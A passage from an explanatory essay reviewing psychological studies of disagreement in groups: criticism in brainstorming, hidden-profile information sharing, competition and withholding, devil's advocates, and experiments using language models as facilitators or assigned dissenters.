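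In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested his rule. They gave 52 groups of five women at the University of California, Berkeley, 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. One woman in each group wrote down the ideas and took no part in the discussion. Some groups got only the task. Others also got instructions to aim for many ideas, say whatever came to mind, and not criticise each other. A third set got the same instructions, except that the last one was to debate and even criticise each other's ideas.

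In the American data, the groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than those given only the task. The groups given Osborn's rule against criticism fell between the two and didn't differ significantly from either. So permission to criticise did no visible harm, but it didn't clearly beat a ban on criticism. Nemeth and colleagues also ran the study in France, and concluded from both countries that telling people to debate generally worked better than Osborn's rule.

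Afterwards, each woman wrote down any ideas she had thought of during the discussion but hadn't mentioned. The women told to debate listed more of these than the women given only the task. They may have had more ideas overall, or the prospect of criticism may have made them hold some back. The experiment tested an invitation to criticise, given to everyone at once with the assurance that research supported it. Nobody was told to object to every idea, and a group that spent 20 minutes with someone who did so might have produced far fewer ideas.

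Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (2021), in *Cooperative Criticism*, tried to explain why earlier studies had disagreed about Osborn's rule. They proposed that people working together take criticism as help, while people competing take it as an attack and start quarrelling. They ran two experiments, the main one based on a real MIT plan, according to MIT Sloan. *Criticism can improve brainstorming and creativity, study suggests*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that encouraging criticism led cooperative groups to produce 16 per cent more ideas, which observers rated 17 per cent more creative, and competitive groups to produce 16 per cent fewer ideas, rated 23 per cent less creative.

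The same instruction therefore helped or hurt depending on how the group saw itself. Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation research you can use* reports the researchers' advice to forbid criticism while opponents are generating ideas and to encourage it when people share a goal. Many groups don't fit either description neatly. The engineer and the councillors all want a safe bridge, but one councillor may also want to see the engineer embarrassed. Habryka similarly wrote that unequal effort is no problem among people who trust each other but becomes one among adversaries. If that is right, a habitual objector could do harm both by taking up time and by convincing people who thought they were cooperating that they are in a contest.

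Who the critic is may also matter. Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors reverted by a newcomer returned to their usual activity within two weeks, while those reverted by an experienced editor were still less active after four. Reverts by anonymous editors also discouraged people less than reverts by registered editors, perhaps because people took them less seriously. Rejection by an established member may feel more like rejection by the whole community, although Halfaker and colleagues suggest that experienced editors may just be better at spotting unhelpful editors and driving them away.

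## Does disagreement bring out what people know, or make them keep it back?

Some of the women in Nemeth's traffic experiment thought of ideas that they never mentioned, so their groups lost a few suggestions. Keeping back a fact can do more harm. Committees exist partly because their members know different things, and a committee may choose badly if they don't share what they know in the meeting.

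Suppose three councillors are choosing between two builders, Archer and Bell, for the footbridge. Seven facts favour Archer, four favour Bell, and all eleven matter equally. All three councillors know the four facts favouring Bell and one of those favouring Archer. Each also knows two more facts favouring Archer that the others don't, perhaps because she has spoken to a different former customer.

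| | Facts for Archer | Facts for Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Each councillor before the meeting | 3 (one that everyone knows, two that only she knows) | 4 (everyone knows them all) |
| All three councillors together | 7 | 4 |

Each councillor arrives knowing four facts in Bell's favour and three in Archer's, so if they vote straight away, Bell wins unanimously. If they pool what they know, Archer wins, with seven facts in his favour to Bell's four. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because members can find the best option only by combining facts they hold separately. A fact is unshared if only one member knows it before the discussion. Archer still comes out ahead if each councillor reveals only one of her two unshared facts, because all three will then know five facts in Archer's favour and four in Bell's.

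But the councillors may well not share everything they know. If each has a one-in-three chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know has a 70 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 33 per cent for a fact only one of them knows. On average, 2.8 facts for Bell and 2.7 for Archer will come up, so Archer's large lead disappears. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which in this case is Bell.

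### The student president and the airline pilot

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, predicted both of these biases and tested how they affect decisions. Groups of four students read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then met to choose one. The best candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student had read everything, 83 per cent of the 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each student had read only two of the eight good points, 18 per cent of the 38 groups chose that candidate, although the four members of each group knew all eight points between them.

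The students knew that others might have different information, but discussion didn't correct their first impressions. In the groups where each student's facts favoured the same wrong candidate, 61 per cent preferred him before the discussion and 75 per cent did afterwards.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out more of what group members knew. In some groups, they gave two members facts that favoured one wrong candidate and the other two facts that favoured another. Only 2 of these 17 groups (12 per cent) chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of the 21 groups (24 per cent) whose members all had facts favouring the same candidate. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that disagreement helped. All seven successful groups happened to include at least two people who had favoured the best candidate from the start.

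It was a weak test, though, because students didn't always form the preferences that their facts were meant to produce. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite a calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended preferences. In their own experiment, they let people form preferences first and then assigned them to groups based on those preferences.

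Their subjects, students in Munich, had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points, which made the best pilot look the worst, with three good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and two bad. The students memorised the points on their sheets, privately named a favourite and handed the sheets back. The experimenters then formed groups of three, told them that one pilot was clearly the best on the full evidence, and asked for a unanimous choice.

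The fourth pilot matters because, with only three options, three members who all disagree must include one who favours the best option. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers used three options, so it couldn't show whether the disagreement had helped or just the presence of that member. With four options, three members can all disagree without any of them favouring the best one.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
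|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

These 135 groups are the best evidence that disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong. Groups in which one member disagreed with the other two did about as well as groups in which all three preferred different pilots.

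The gap between 7 and 26 per cent is less secure than the one between 26 and 62. If one more of the agreeing groups had chosen correctly, the first gap would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The experimenters also couldn't form the groups entirely at random. Whenever they could, they put together people who agreed, and they relied on a few students happening to like the best pilot. Students who liked him on such poor evidence may have been unusual in other ways, perhaps better at judging which points mattered.

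### Why the disagreeing groups did better

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with about 15 for groups that agreed. The disagreeing groups also mentioned more of the available facts, 71 per cent compared with 54 per cent, and repeated each one about twice as often. In one of the agreeing groups, members mentioned no facts and ended the discussion once they had told each other whom they preferred and found that they agreed.

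The disagreeing groups in which nobody was right at first talked for about ten minutes longer than the agreeing groups and were 19 percentage points more likely to choose correctly. That is roughly 55 minutes of extra discussion for each extra correct decision, which would be time well spent for an airline hiring a pilot.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a cause appears to work through a step in between, in this case how much the group talked about the best pilot. Agreeing groups mentioned 46 per cent of the facts about him. Disagreeing groups mentioned 58 per cent if nobody supported him and 77 per cent if somebody did. Once the researchers accounted for how much each group talked about him, whether the group had disagreed no longer helped to predict whether it would succeed.

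A supporter got the best pilot discussed by arguing for him. When he had no supporter, disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making the discussion longer and fuller, so more facts about him came up along with everything else. Members of disagreeing groups also spent less of their time repeating facts that everyone knew or that suited their own favourite, but this seemed to matter less.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the success rates, because the researchers didn't control how much groups talked about the best pilot. A group that had begun to suspect he was the best would discuss him more. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also mention other experiments in which groups discussed more without deciding better, so making a meeting longer isn't enough.

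### Preferring another option and objecting to a statement

The members of these groups disagreed about which pilot to hire, but they had no instructions to dispute whatever the others said, and nothing suggests that anyone did. A councillor who prefers Archer has a reason to bring up new facts about Archer, whereas objecting to every statement keeps the meeting on what people have already said. In a hidden profile, most of that is likely to be information everyone had before the meeting.

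The three councillors choosing a builder might have 20 minutes. If each fact takes a minute to state, they can get through all eleven and choose Archer. If one of them objects to every fact, and each objection takes two minutes to answer, they will get through only six. If the five facts that everybody knows come up first, only one new fact will come up, and nobody will end up knowing more facts in Archer's favour than in Bell's. The discussion will have been long and intense, as in the successful groups, but without the extra facts.

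A habitual objector might still have helped the group that mentioned no facts before choosing a pilot. "How do you know he's the best?" would have been a good question, even from someone who asks it about everything. So automatic disagreement could help when a group has made a decision without discussing it, but do harm once a discussion is under way. The pilot-selection experiment doesn't test either possibility.

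The experiment also required a unanimous choice, so members had to settle their disagreement somehow, whereas a council that votes by majority can outvote its dissenter after two minutes. The members' disagreement could end because each had a real preference that new facts might change. An automatic objector may have no preference of his own, in which case his objections aren't the kind of disagreement that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied.

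### When people keep facts to themselves

The groups choosing a pilot had little reason to hide anything, since a correct choice entered all three members in a draw for music vouchers. Colleagues often have to make decisions together while competing for credit or promotion. Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, studied how competition affects the sharing of facts.

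Toma and Butera asked groups of three French students to work out who had caused a road accident. There were four suspects and 28 clues. Every member got 19 of the clues, and the other nine were split evenly among the three. The clues were designed to make each student suspect a different innocent person, and each student also held a clue that could clear somebody else's suspect. The students could see which clues only they had, so they could hold them back on purpose. The researchers told half the groups to find the best answer together, and told members of the other groups to outdo each other by being the first to offer it.

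| | Cooperating groups | Competing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unshared clues as a share of all clues mentioned, first experiment | 65% | 38% |
| The same, second experiment | 62% | 34% |
| Groups in which all members found the culprit, first experiment | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| The same, second experiment | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

A race encourages people to hurry, and the competing groups in the first experiment did stop sooner, after just over two minutes on average instead of about three and a half. But hurrying alone should have reduced every kind of clue they mentioned. They mentioned much less unshared information than the cooperating groups, but the amount of shared information didn't differ significantly. In the second experiment, members of competing groups also reported more mistrust, which statistically accounted for the effect of competition on what they disclosed.

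Each member's clues pointed to a different innocent person, so the members of both kinds of group should have disagreed at the start, and all been wrong. The groups in the pilot experiment that succeeded 26 per cent of the time started from a similar position, but here the cooperating groups nearly always succeeded. The accident was probably an easier puzzle, particularly for people who knew which clues were theirs alone. Even so, the result suggests that people can disagree completely and still tell each other what they know, as long as they aren't trying to beat each other.

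Members of the cooperating groups also contradicted each other more. They ruled out somebody's suspect about four times per discussion, compared with about one and a half times in competing groups. How often a group did this predicted its success better than how much unshared information its members mentioned. A student who objects that it couldn't be Mrs Y because the culprit was a man also tells the others something they didn't know, whereas "You can't be sure it's Mrs Y" is an objection that adds no information.

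Competition also affects how people respond to disagreement. Toma, Gilles and Butera (2013), in *Strategic use of preference confirmation in group decision making*, found that competing members stuck to their own preferences more when others disagreed with them and less when others agreed, apparently to make themselves look good. In *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues told some group members that they were the experts. These experts revealed less of what only they knew if they were competing, and more if they were cooperating. A council that introduces its engineer as the expert may therefore hear less from him if he thinks the councillors are trying to defeat him.

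Toma and Butera changed people's goals, not how much anyone objected, so none of this shows that constant objections make people withhold facts. The link is plausible if a habitual objector makes colleagues feel they are competing, as Habryka's account of adversarial exchanges suggests. An engineer who expects an attack on whatever he says might reasonably say only what he can prove. But a group might also get used to its objector and stop taking his objections personally, in which case he would waste time without making anyone withhold facts.

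People who aren't trying to win can also keep quiet, because they are afraid of looking ignorant or difficult. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson calls a team's shared belief that its members can take risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help, "psychological safety". In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors. The study can't show which came first, since teams that handle errors well may come to feel safer as a result.

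People can disagree and still feel psychologically safe. A councillor may feel safe with a colleague who tells her bluntly that she has misread the inspection report, if he listens to her answer and doesn't hold the mistake against her. She may feel less safe with a polite colleague who finds something wrong with everything she says.

An objector may especially discourage someone with an unshared fact, because nobody else can back her up. If a councillor says that the old bridge has a handrail, everyone can confirm it. If she says that a former customer complained about Bell's welding, she is the only witness, and "How do you know that's true?" is much harder to answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite research in which people already judged unshared facts less credible and less important than shared ones, partly because others couldn't confirm them. So even if an objector asks everyone the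 same question, it will be hardest to answer about the facts the group most needs. A councillor who expects the question may decide that a half-remembered phone call isn't worth mentioning.

### Hearing a fact and using it

Reviews of many experiments confirm that groups struggle with hidden profiles. Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. This supports Stasser and Titus's result, in which the likelihood fell by a factor of about four and a half. Larger groups tend to talk longer and discuss more of the facts everyone already knows, but they don't necessarily bring out more unshared ones.

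In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that groups that shared more information performed better in every kind of setting they examined. Groups shared more when they cooperated, when their discussions had more structure, and when it was easier to demonstrate that an answer was right. They shared less when their members' knowledge overlapped less, even though those groups have the most to gain from sharing.

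People can still choose badly after all the facts come out. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave each person partial information about job candidates, then a written record of a group discussion in which every fact came out. These readers had all the facts and nobody hurrying them into agreeing, but they still hardly ever found the best candidate. People tend to accept facts that support their first preference at face value and examine contrary facts more critically. This resembles Scott Alexander's "isolated demand for rigour", except that people make the demand silently and probably don't notice.

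On the other hand, Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of groups' decisions did depend on how much unshared information they discussed, but not on how much shared information they discussed. Their groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Their finding is compatible with the previous one if a group needs to hear the unshared facts but may then give them too little weight.

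Real disagreement may have an advantage here over simply collecting facts. If three councillors all prefer Bell, each can dismiss a fact in Archer's favour as a minor point, and the other two will probably agree. If they prefer three different firms, at least one of them will have no reason to defend Bell. A habitual objector would also question the facts in Bell's favour, which the others accept too easily, but he would question those in Archer's favour just as much. The effect on the decision would depend on which facts the group still accepted after his objections, and the facts that only some councillors had known beforehand would have fewer people to defend them.

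### Asking for facts

People can draw out unshared facts without opposing anybody. The simplest way is to ask each member, before anyone states a preference, what she knows that the others may not. The blog post *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarises a 2004 review of this research, reports that people mention more unshared facts if someone tells them to try to recall relevant information before the meeting. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a study of groups whose leader initially preferred the wrong option. These groups decided better if the leader invited participation than if he directed the discussion.

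It also seems to help if people know which of their facts are unshared. The students investigating the road accident had theirs labelled, and in the first experiment their groups mentioned on average 6.8 of the 9 unshared clues but only 8.2 of the 19 shared ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Toma and Butera credit the labels, but they had no unlabelled groups for comparison, and the unshared clues were also more useful. Councillors usually can't tell which of their facts are unshared, but they could find out if each wrote down what they know about Archer and Bell and they compared lists.

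*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of several ways of asking people to share what they know. In the study, 281 groups of five people each had ten minutes of online chat to choose a city for a sporting event. The full set of 30 facts favoured one city, but each person's own facts favoured another. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start telling them to encourage everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The facilitators had no facts about the cities and took no side. Their job was to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

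Groups with the language model mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than those with a human facilitator. The opening message and the human facilitator made no significant difference. The model sent fewer but much longer messages than the human facilitators. It addressed a particular person in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators, often to point out that the group hadn't heard from that person yet. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups with the model, compared with 39 per cent of those with no help.

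The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model is better than a skilled human facilitator. People found the model somewhat more distracting than the human facilitators, and one said it made them feel singled out. But groups with the model were about as happy with their discussions as other groups, and just as willing to work together again.

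The extra facts didn't improve the decisions. Groups chose the best city 23 per cent of the time with the language model, 30 per cent with a human facilitator, 21 per cent with the opening message and 31 per cent with no help. These differences could be due to chance. With only about 70 groups of each kind, the model could have raised the success rate by a few percentage points or lowered it by twenty.

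If the groups with the model had counted the good and bad points that came up in their chat, 63 per cent would have chosen the best city. In all kinds of group, the final choice was more closely tied to facts about the city that had looked best at first than to facts about the other cities. Alsobay and colleagues suspect that people kept favouring the city they had started with. They suggest that a facilitator might do better to pause the discussion now and then so the group can weigh what it has heard, or to have members rank the options in stages.

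## Can a group assign someone to disagree?

The groups that chose the best airline pilot had real disagreement, because their members preferred different candidates before they met. Members who all agree can't change their minds just to improve the discussion, but the group can ask one of them to argue the other side.

The role of devil's advocate comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by disputing the miracles. The Church dropped the position in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it heard the case against her from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who really thought she was a fraud.

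Of the roles studied in experiments, the devil's advocate is the closest to an automatic objector. Both would object whatever they thought of the proposal, so the group learns nothing about it just from their objecting. But the advocate's role is public and temporary. If the parish chair gives a councillor ten minutes to argue against repairing the footbridge, the council uses ten minutes plus the time it takes to reply, whereas the man who objected to all 100 statements took up 500 minutes. One advantage of the habitual objector is that people who don't know him may think he is sincere.

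### The same words from a believer and a role-player

Nemeth had doubted for years that devil's advocates work. In 1998 she and three graduate students at Berkeley began testing this, and they published the results in 2001. They sat four people at a table with partitions between them and had them discuss a personal injury case by computer. Each person chose one of eight levels of compensation for pain and suffering, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". The researchers had picked a case in which people favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

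The computer supplied all the messages that seemed to come from the other three. Two of these supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was his honest opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases, and recorded which side each one favoured.

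People who faced an honest dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the low award they had started with. Nemeth writes in Spirituality & Health that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right.

The label had a large effect, but the case had no correct award, so the experiment can't show that the more balanced thinkers would have reached a better decision. If the low award was fair, there was nothing wrong with finding more reasons for it.

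The scripts also gave the devil's advocate and the honest dissenter equally good arguments. In a real meeting, the devil's advocate would have to think of his own. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue for things they didn't believe and made superficial points. The gap between real and assigned dissent may therefore be wider outside the laboratory.

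Perhaps the devil's advocate failed because nobody knew what he really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this in a second experiment. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and one member secretly worked for the researchers and typed from a script. In one version, she seemed to disagree on her own initiative. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her own view, knew that she privately agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Afterwards the participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality.

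People who had faced the unprompted dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced a devil's advocate. None of the three versions of the devil's advocate did better than the others. In the last version, the woman believed her case, everybody knew that she did, and she typed the same words as the unprompted dissenter. The benefit disappeared only because somebody had asked her to argue it.

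Nemeth suggests several reasons. Listeners don't know how a role-player's words relate to her beliefs, they can't hope to change the mind of someone who is acting, and acting takes no courage. The first reason can't explain the last version, because the group knew what the woman believed. The third reason fits better, since contradicting three other people unasked shows that she thinks the point is worth the trouble, while doing it on request shows only that she is cooperative.

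If that is right, people have some reason to take an assigned objection less seriously, since they would have heard it whether or not anybody had doubts. But the arguments were just as good and still needed an answer.

The first experiment measured thoughts and this one measured solutions, but neither tested whether people made more accurate decisions. The number and quality of solutions matter to a council that wants ideas for crossing the river, but extra ideas may not help a council decide which of two builders is better.

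Nemeth does think one kind of assigned opposition comes close to real disagreement. She told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a memo against each stock it has decided to buy. Writing the memo takes several days, and its author has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth offers no figures on how well this works. Still, it seems plausible that someone who spends days building a case will start to believe some of it, which is less likely in a ten-minute chat.

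### Better plans and less enthusiasm

Management researchers have judged devil's advocates more favourably, partly because they usually compared groups that had one with groups that had no organised opposition. Many also tested dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must propose a rival plan as well as attack the first one. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan reported in 1986 that groups using either technique made better strategic decisions than groups that sought a consensus.

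Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same among up-and-coming middle managers. Managers in the groups with organised opposition said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. With practice, groups using any of the three methods made better decisions more quickly, and the managers were happier with the process.

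Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared groups' recommendations with those of their individual members. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than their best member, while consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average member.

In Valacich and Schwenk (1995), *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more options and made better choices than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert-based method with no built-in conflict. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of earlier experiments, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

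*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) reports an experiment in which 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups using dialectical inquiry. Every group used one of these two methods, so the experiment doesn't show that a devil's advocate is better than no assigned dissent. The researchers had also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly how many sides of a problem they tend to see. When the low scorers worked with a devil's advocate, their recommendations were worse than the other groups' and they took part less equally. Perhaps they could see problems with their plan but needed the rival plan that dialectical inquiry provides to show them what to do instead.

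Nemeth's results and these conflict less than they seem to, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still be worse than a real dissenter. Nemeth also found that people respond to an advocate by defending their first view. That is harder to reconcile with better plans, but defending a plan may improve it. A treasurer who expects an attack on his budget may notice that he left out the insurance premium while preparing his reply, even if he never considers a different budget. This can't be the whole explanation, because Valacich and Schwenk's groups did consider more options.

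The quality of a strategic plan is also partly a matter of opinion, but in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested groups on a hidden profile task, which has a best answer. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller when the best answer is harder to uncover.

Their groups with an advocate also had more relationship conflict, meaning personal friction between members. This is a problem for the technique because, as Nemeth points out, people use devil's advocates hoping to get the stimulation of dissent without the dislike. Waddell and colleagues would use one only in teams already used to constructive criticism. Han and Martelaro add that the person who plays the part can become disliked or isolated.

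The managers' lower acceptance of their decisions is harder to interpret. They may have been less enthusiastic because they had heard what was wrong with the plan, in which case the consensus groups were happier partly because they knew less about the problems with theirs. But people still have to carry out the plan, and a council that narrowly approves a repair after a harsh debate may struggle to find volunteers to do the work.

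### Adding an advocate to a real disagreement

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested real and assigned dissent in one experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some of the groups also used a devil's advocate.

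The researchers studied what information the groups would look for. Groups tend to seek support for the option they already favour. For example, a council leaning towards repair might ask to hear only from villages whose repaired bridges had held up. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, and members' confidence helped to explain the result. This is probably because a real dissenter makes the others less sure of themselves, so they check, whereas a group can listen to a devil's advocate and remain just as certain that he is wrong.

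Several of the same researchers later found a case where combining real disagreement with a devil's advocate helped. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. People first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then put them in groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

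The procedure may have kept the majority from outvoting the third member before she finished explaining herself, or the advocate may have argued better by drawing on a colleague's real doubts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Less escalation also isn't always an improvement. A council that has spent £8,000 on a £10,000 repair may be right to spend the last £2,000 even if the work has gone badly.

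These two experiments suggest that a chair should look for a real disagreement before inventing one, for example by asking everyone to write down a preference before the discussion. If one councillor prefers replacement, the chair should probably say that not everyone agrees and let her speak for herself, rather than appoint her devil's advocate. In Nemeth's second experiment, even a sincere dissenter lost her effect once she was arguing on request.

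### A language model in the role

A language model can play devil's advocate so that no group member has to risk becoming unpopular by doing it. Han and Martelaro describe an early attempt from 2024, in which Chiang and colleagues gave teams a model that challenged their conclusions in a risk-prediction task. The model improved decisions under some conditions.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, report a clearer success. They had 138 groups of three use an online chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The group had ten facts about each candidate. All three members knew four of these, and each member also knew two that the others didn't. In two thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the conversation. After each message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play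 devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it took that action. It wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member.

| | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | Unshared facts mentioned about the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Model writing privately to each member | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| Model writing to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

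This is much better than the result Alsobay and colleagues got from a model that gathered facts but took no side. It's unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed, because most groups also got the summaries, and Córdova and colleagues didn't test the three kinds of message separately.

The tasks also differed. Alsobay's groups all started out favouring the same wrong city. Here, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one member in each group should have favoured the right one from the start. The model therefore added assigned dissent to a real disagreement, the combination that reduced escalation in Greitemeyer's experiment.

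Some of the gain may have come from greater agreement. A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. They also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a candidate. In some groups, the model may have helped two people who were already right win over the third.

The researchers told GPT-5 to favour an objection when people agreed quickly without raising alternatives or critical questions, so unlike someone who objects to everything, it had little reason to object while they were already arguing. It hadn't seen the candidates' ratings and couldn't tell a correct consensus from a mistaken one, so its objection wasn't evidence that the group was wrong. But it could make a hasty group look again at what its members knew.

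Assigned dissent might also help a member who is afraid to disagree. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". They gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, and told the junior that the seniors would decide on a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and another with GPT-4o, which posted a gentle counterargument every eight messages.

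In half the groups, the model wrote only its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which the model reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell when they were reading the junior's opinion.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Model's own counterarguments | Model also relayed the junior's views |
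|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors liked having a model that argued with the seniors. One said that because the model was dissenting too, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". This sounds like the relief that Asch's subjects got from a single ally. But the juniors didn't send more messages, and across the whole experiment the groups still chose what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time.

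The private channel, which Lee and colleagues had designed to protect the juniors, made them feel worse. Several had expected their opinions to carry more weight coming from the model, then watched the seniors pass over them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Because the model delivered them, a junior's real objections looked like role-play, and the seniors treated them that way. There were only 12 juniors in each half of the experiment, though, and those with the channel also had to write messages to the model while following the chat, then wait up to eight turns for it to speak.

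### Is a machine better than a person in the role?

None of these experiments had a model and a human devil's advocate raise the same objections, so they can't show which does better. Alsobay and colleagues compared a model with human facilitators and found no significant difference in the groups' decisions, but neither kind of facilitator argued a side. Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators.

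Indirect evidence suggests that a machine has less influence than a person. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language models exchanged messages in pairs over 40 rounds, and people were less willing to adopt a partner's contributions if they thought the partner was an AI. This reluctance was weaker in groups with a high proportion of AI members. If people take an assigned dissenter less seriously because she needed no courage to speak, they have even less reason to take a program seriously.

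Some of this may come from weak arguments. The senior who ignored the AI also complained that its questions seemed arbitrary and unconnected to the discussion. GPT-4o was two years old when Lee and colleagues published, and a newer model would probably argue better. Better arguments might not sway another senior, who said the model's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person.

A group may not need an opponent of either kind to get some of the benefit. Han and Martelaro had 45 design students, each working alone, redesign a city's website for reporting problems such as potholes. Halfway through, some students only reflected on their proposals. Others got critical comments from a language model, written in a deliberately adversarial tone from the point of view of residents, city staff and others affected. The rest got written instructions for thinking up such objections themselves.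 Both the model's comments and the instructions led students to reconsider and improve their proposals more than reflection alone did. Students with the model came up with more new ideas than those with the instructions, and also discarded more.

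## When does challenge improve a group's judgement?

Disagreement helped groups find the best pilot, but the seniors in Lee's experiment usually got their way even when a language model argued against them. Challenge seems most useful when people can show that an answer is right, when they argue about the work rather than each other, when they want the same outcome, and when they know before making up their minds that they will have to explain themselves. The evidence is strongest for the first condition, because researchers can check whether a group got the answer right.

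### Answers that people can show to be right

Much of this evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

Most people get this wrong, often by choosing E and 4. The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

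About 9 per cent of people solve the puzzle alone, but 75 per cent of groups did in a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, according to Massolo and Traversi's *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two later studies with smaller gains. Success rose from 9 per cent alone to 50 per cent in groups in one, and from 20 to 63 per cent in the other.

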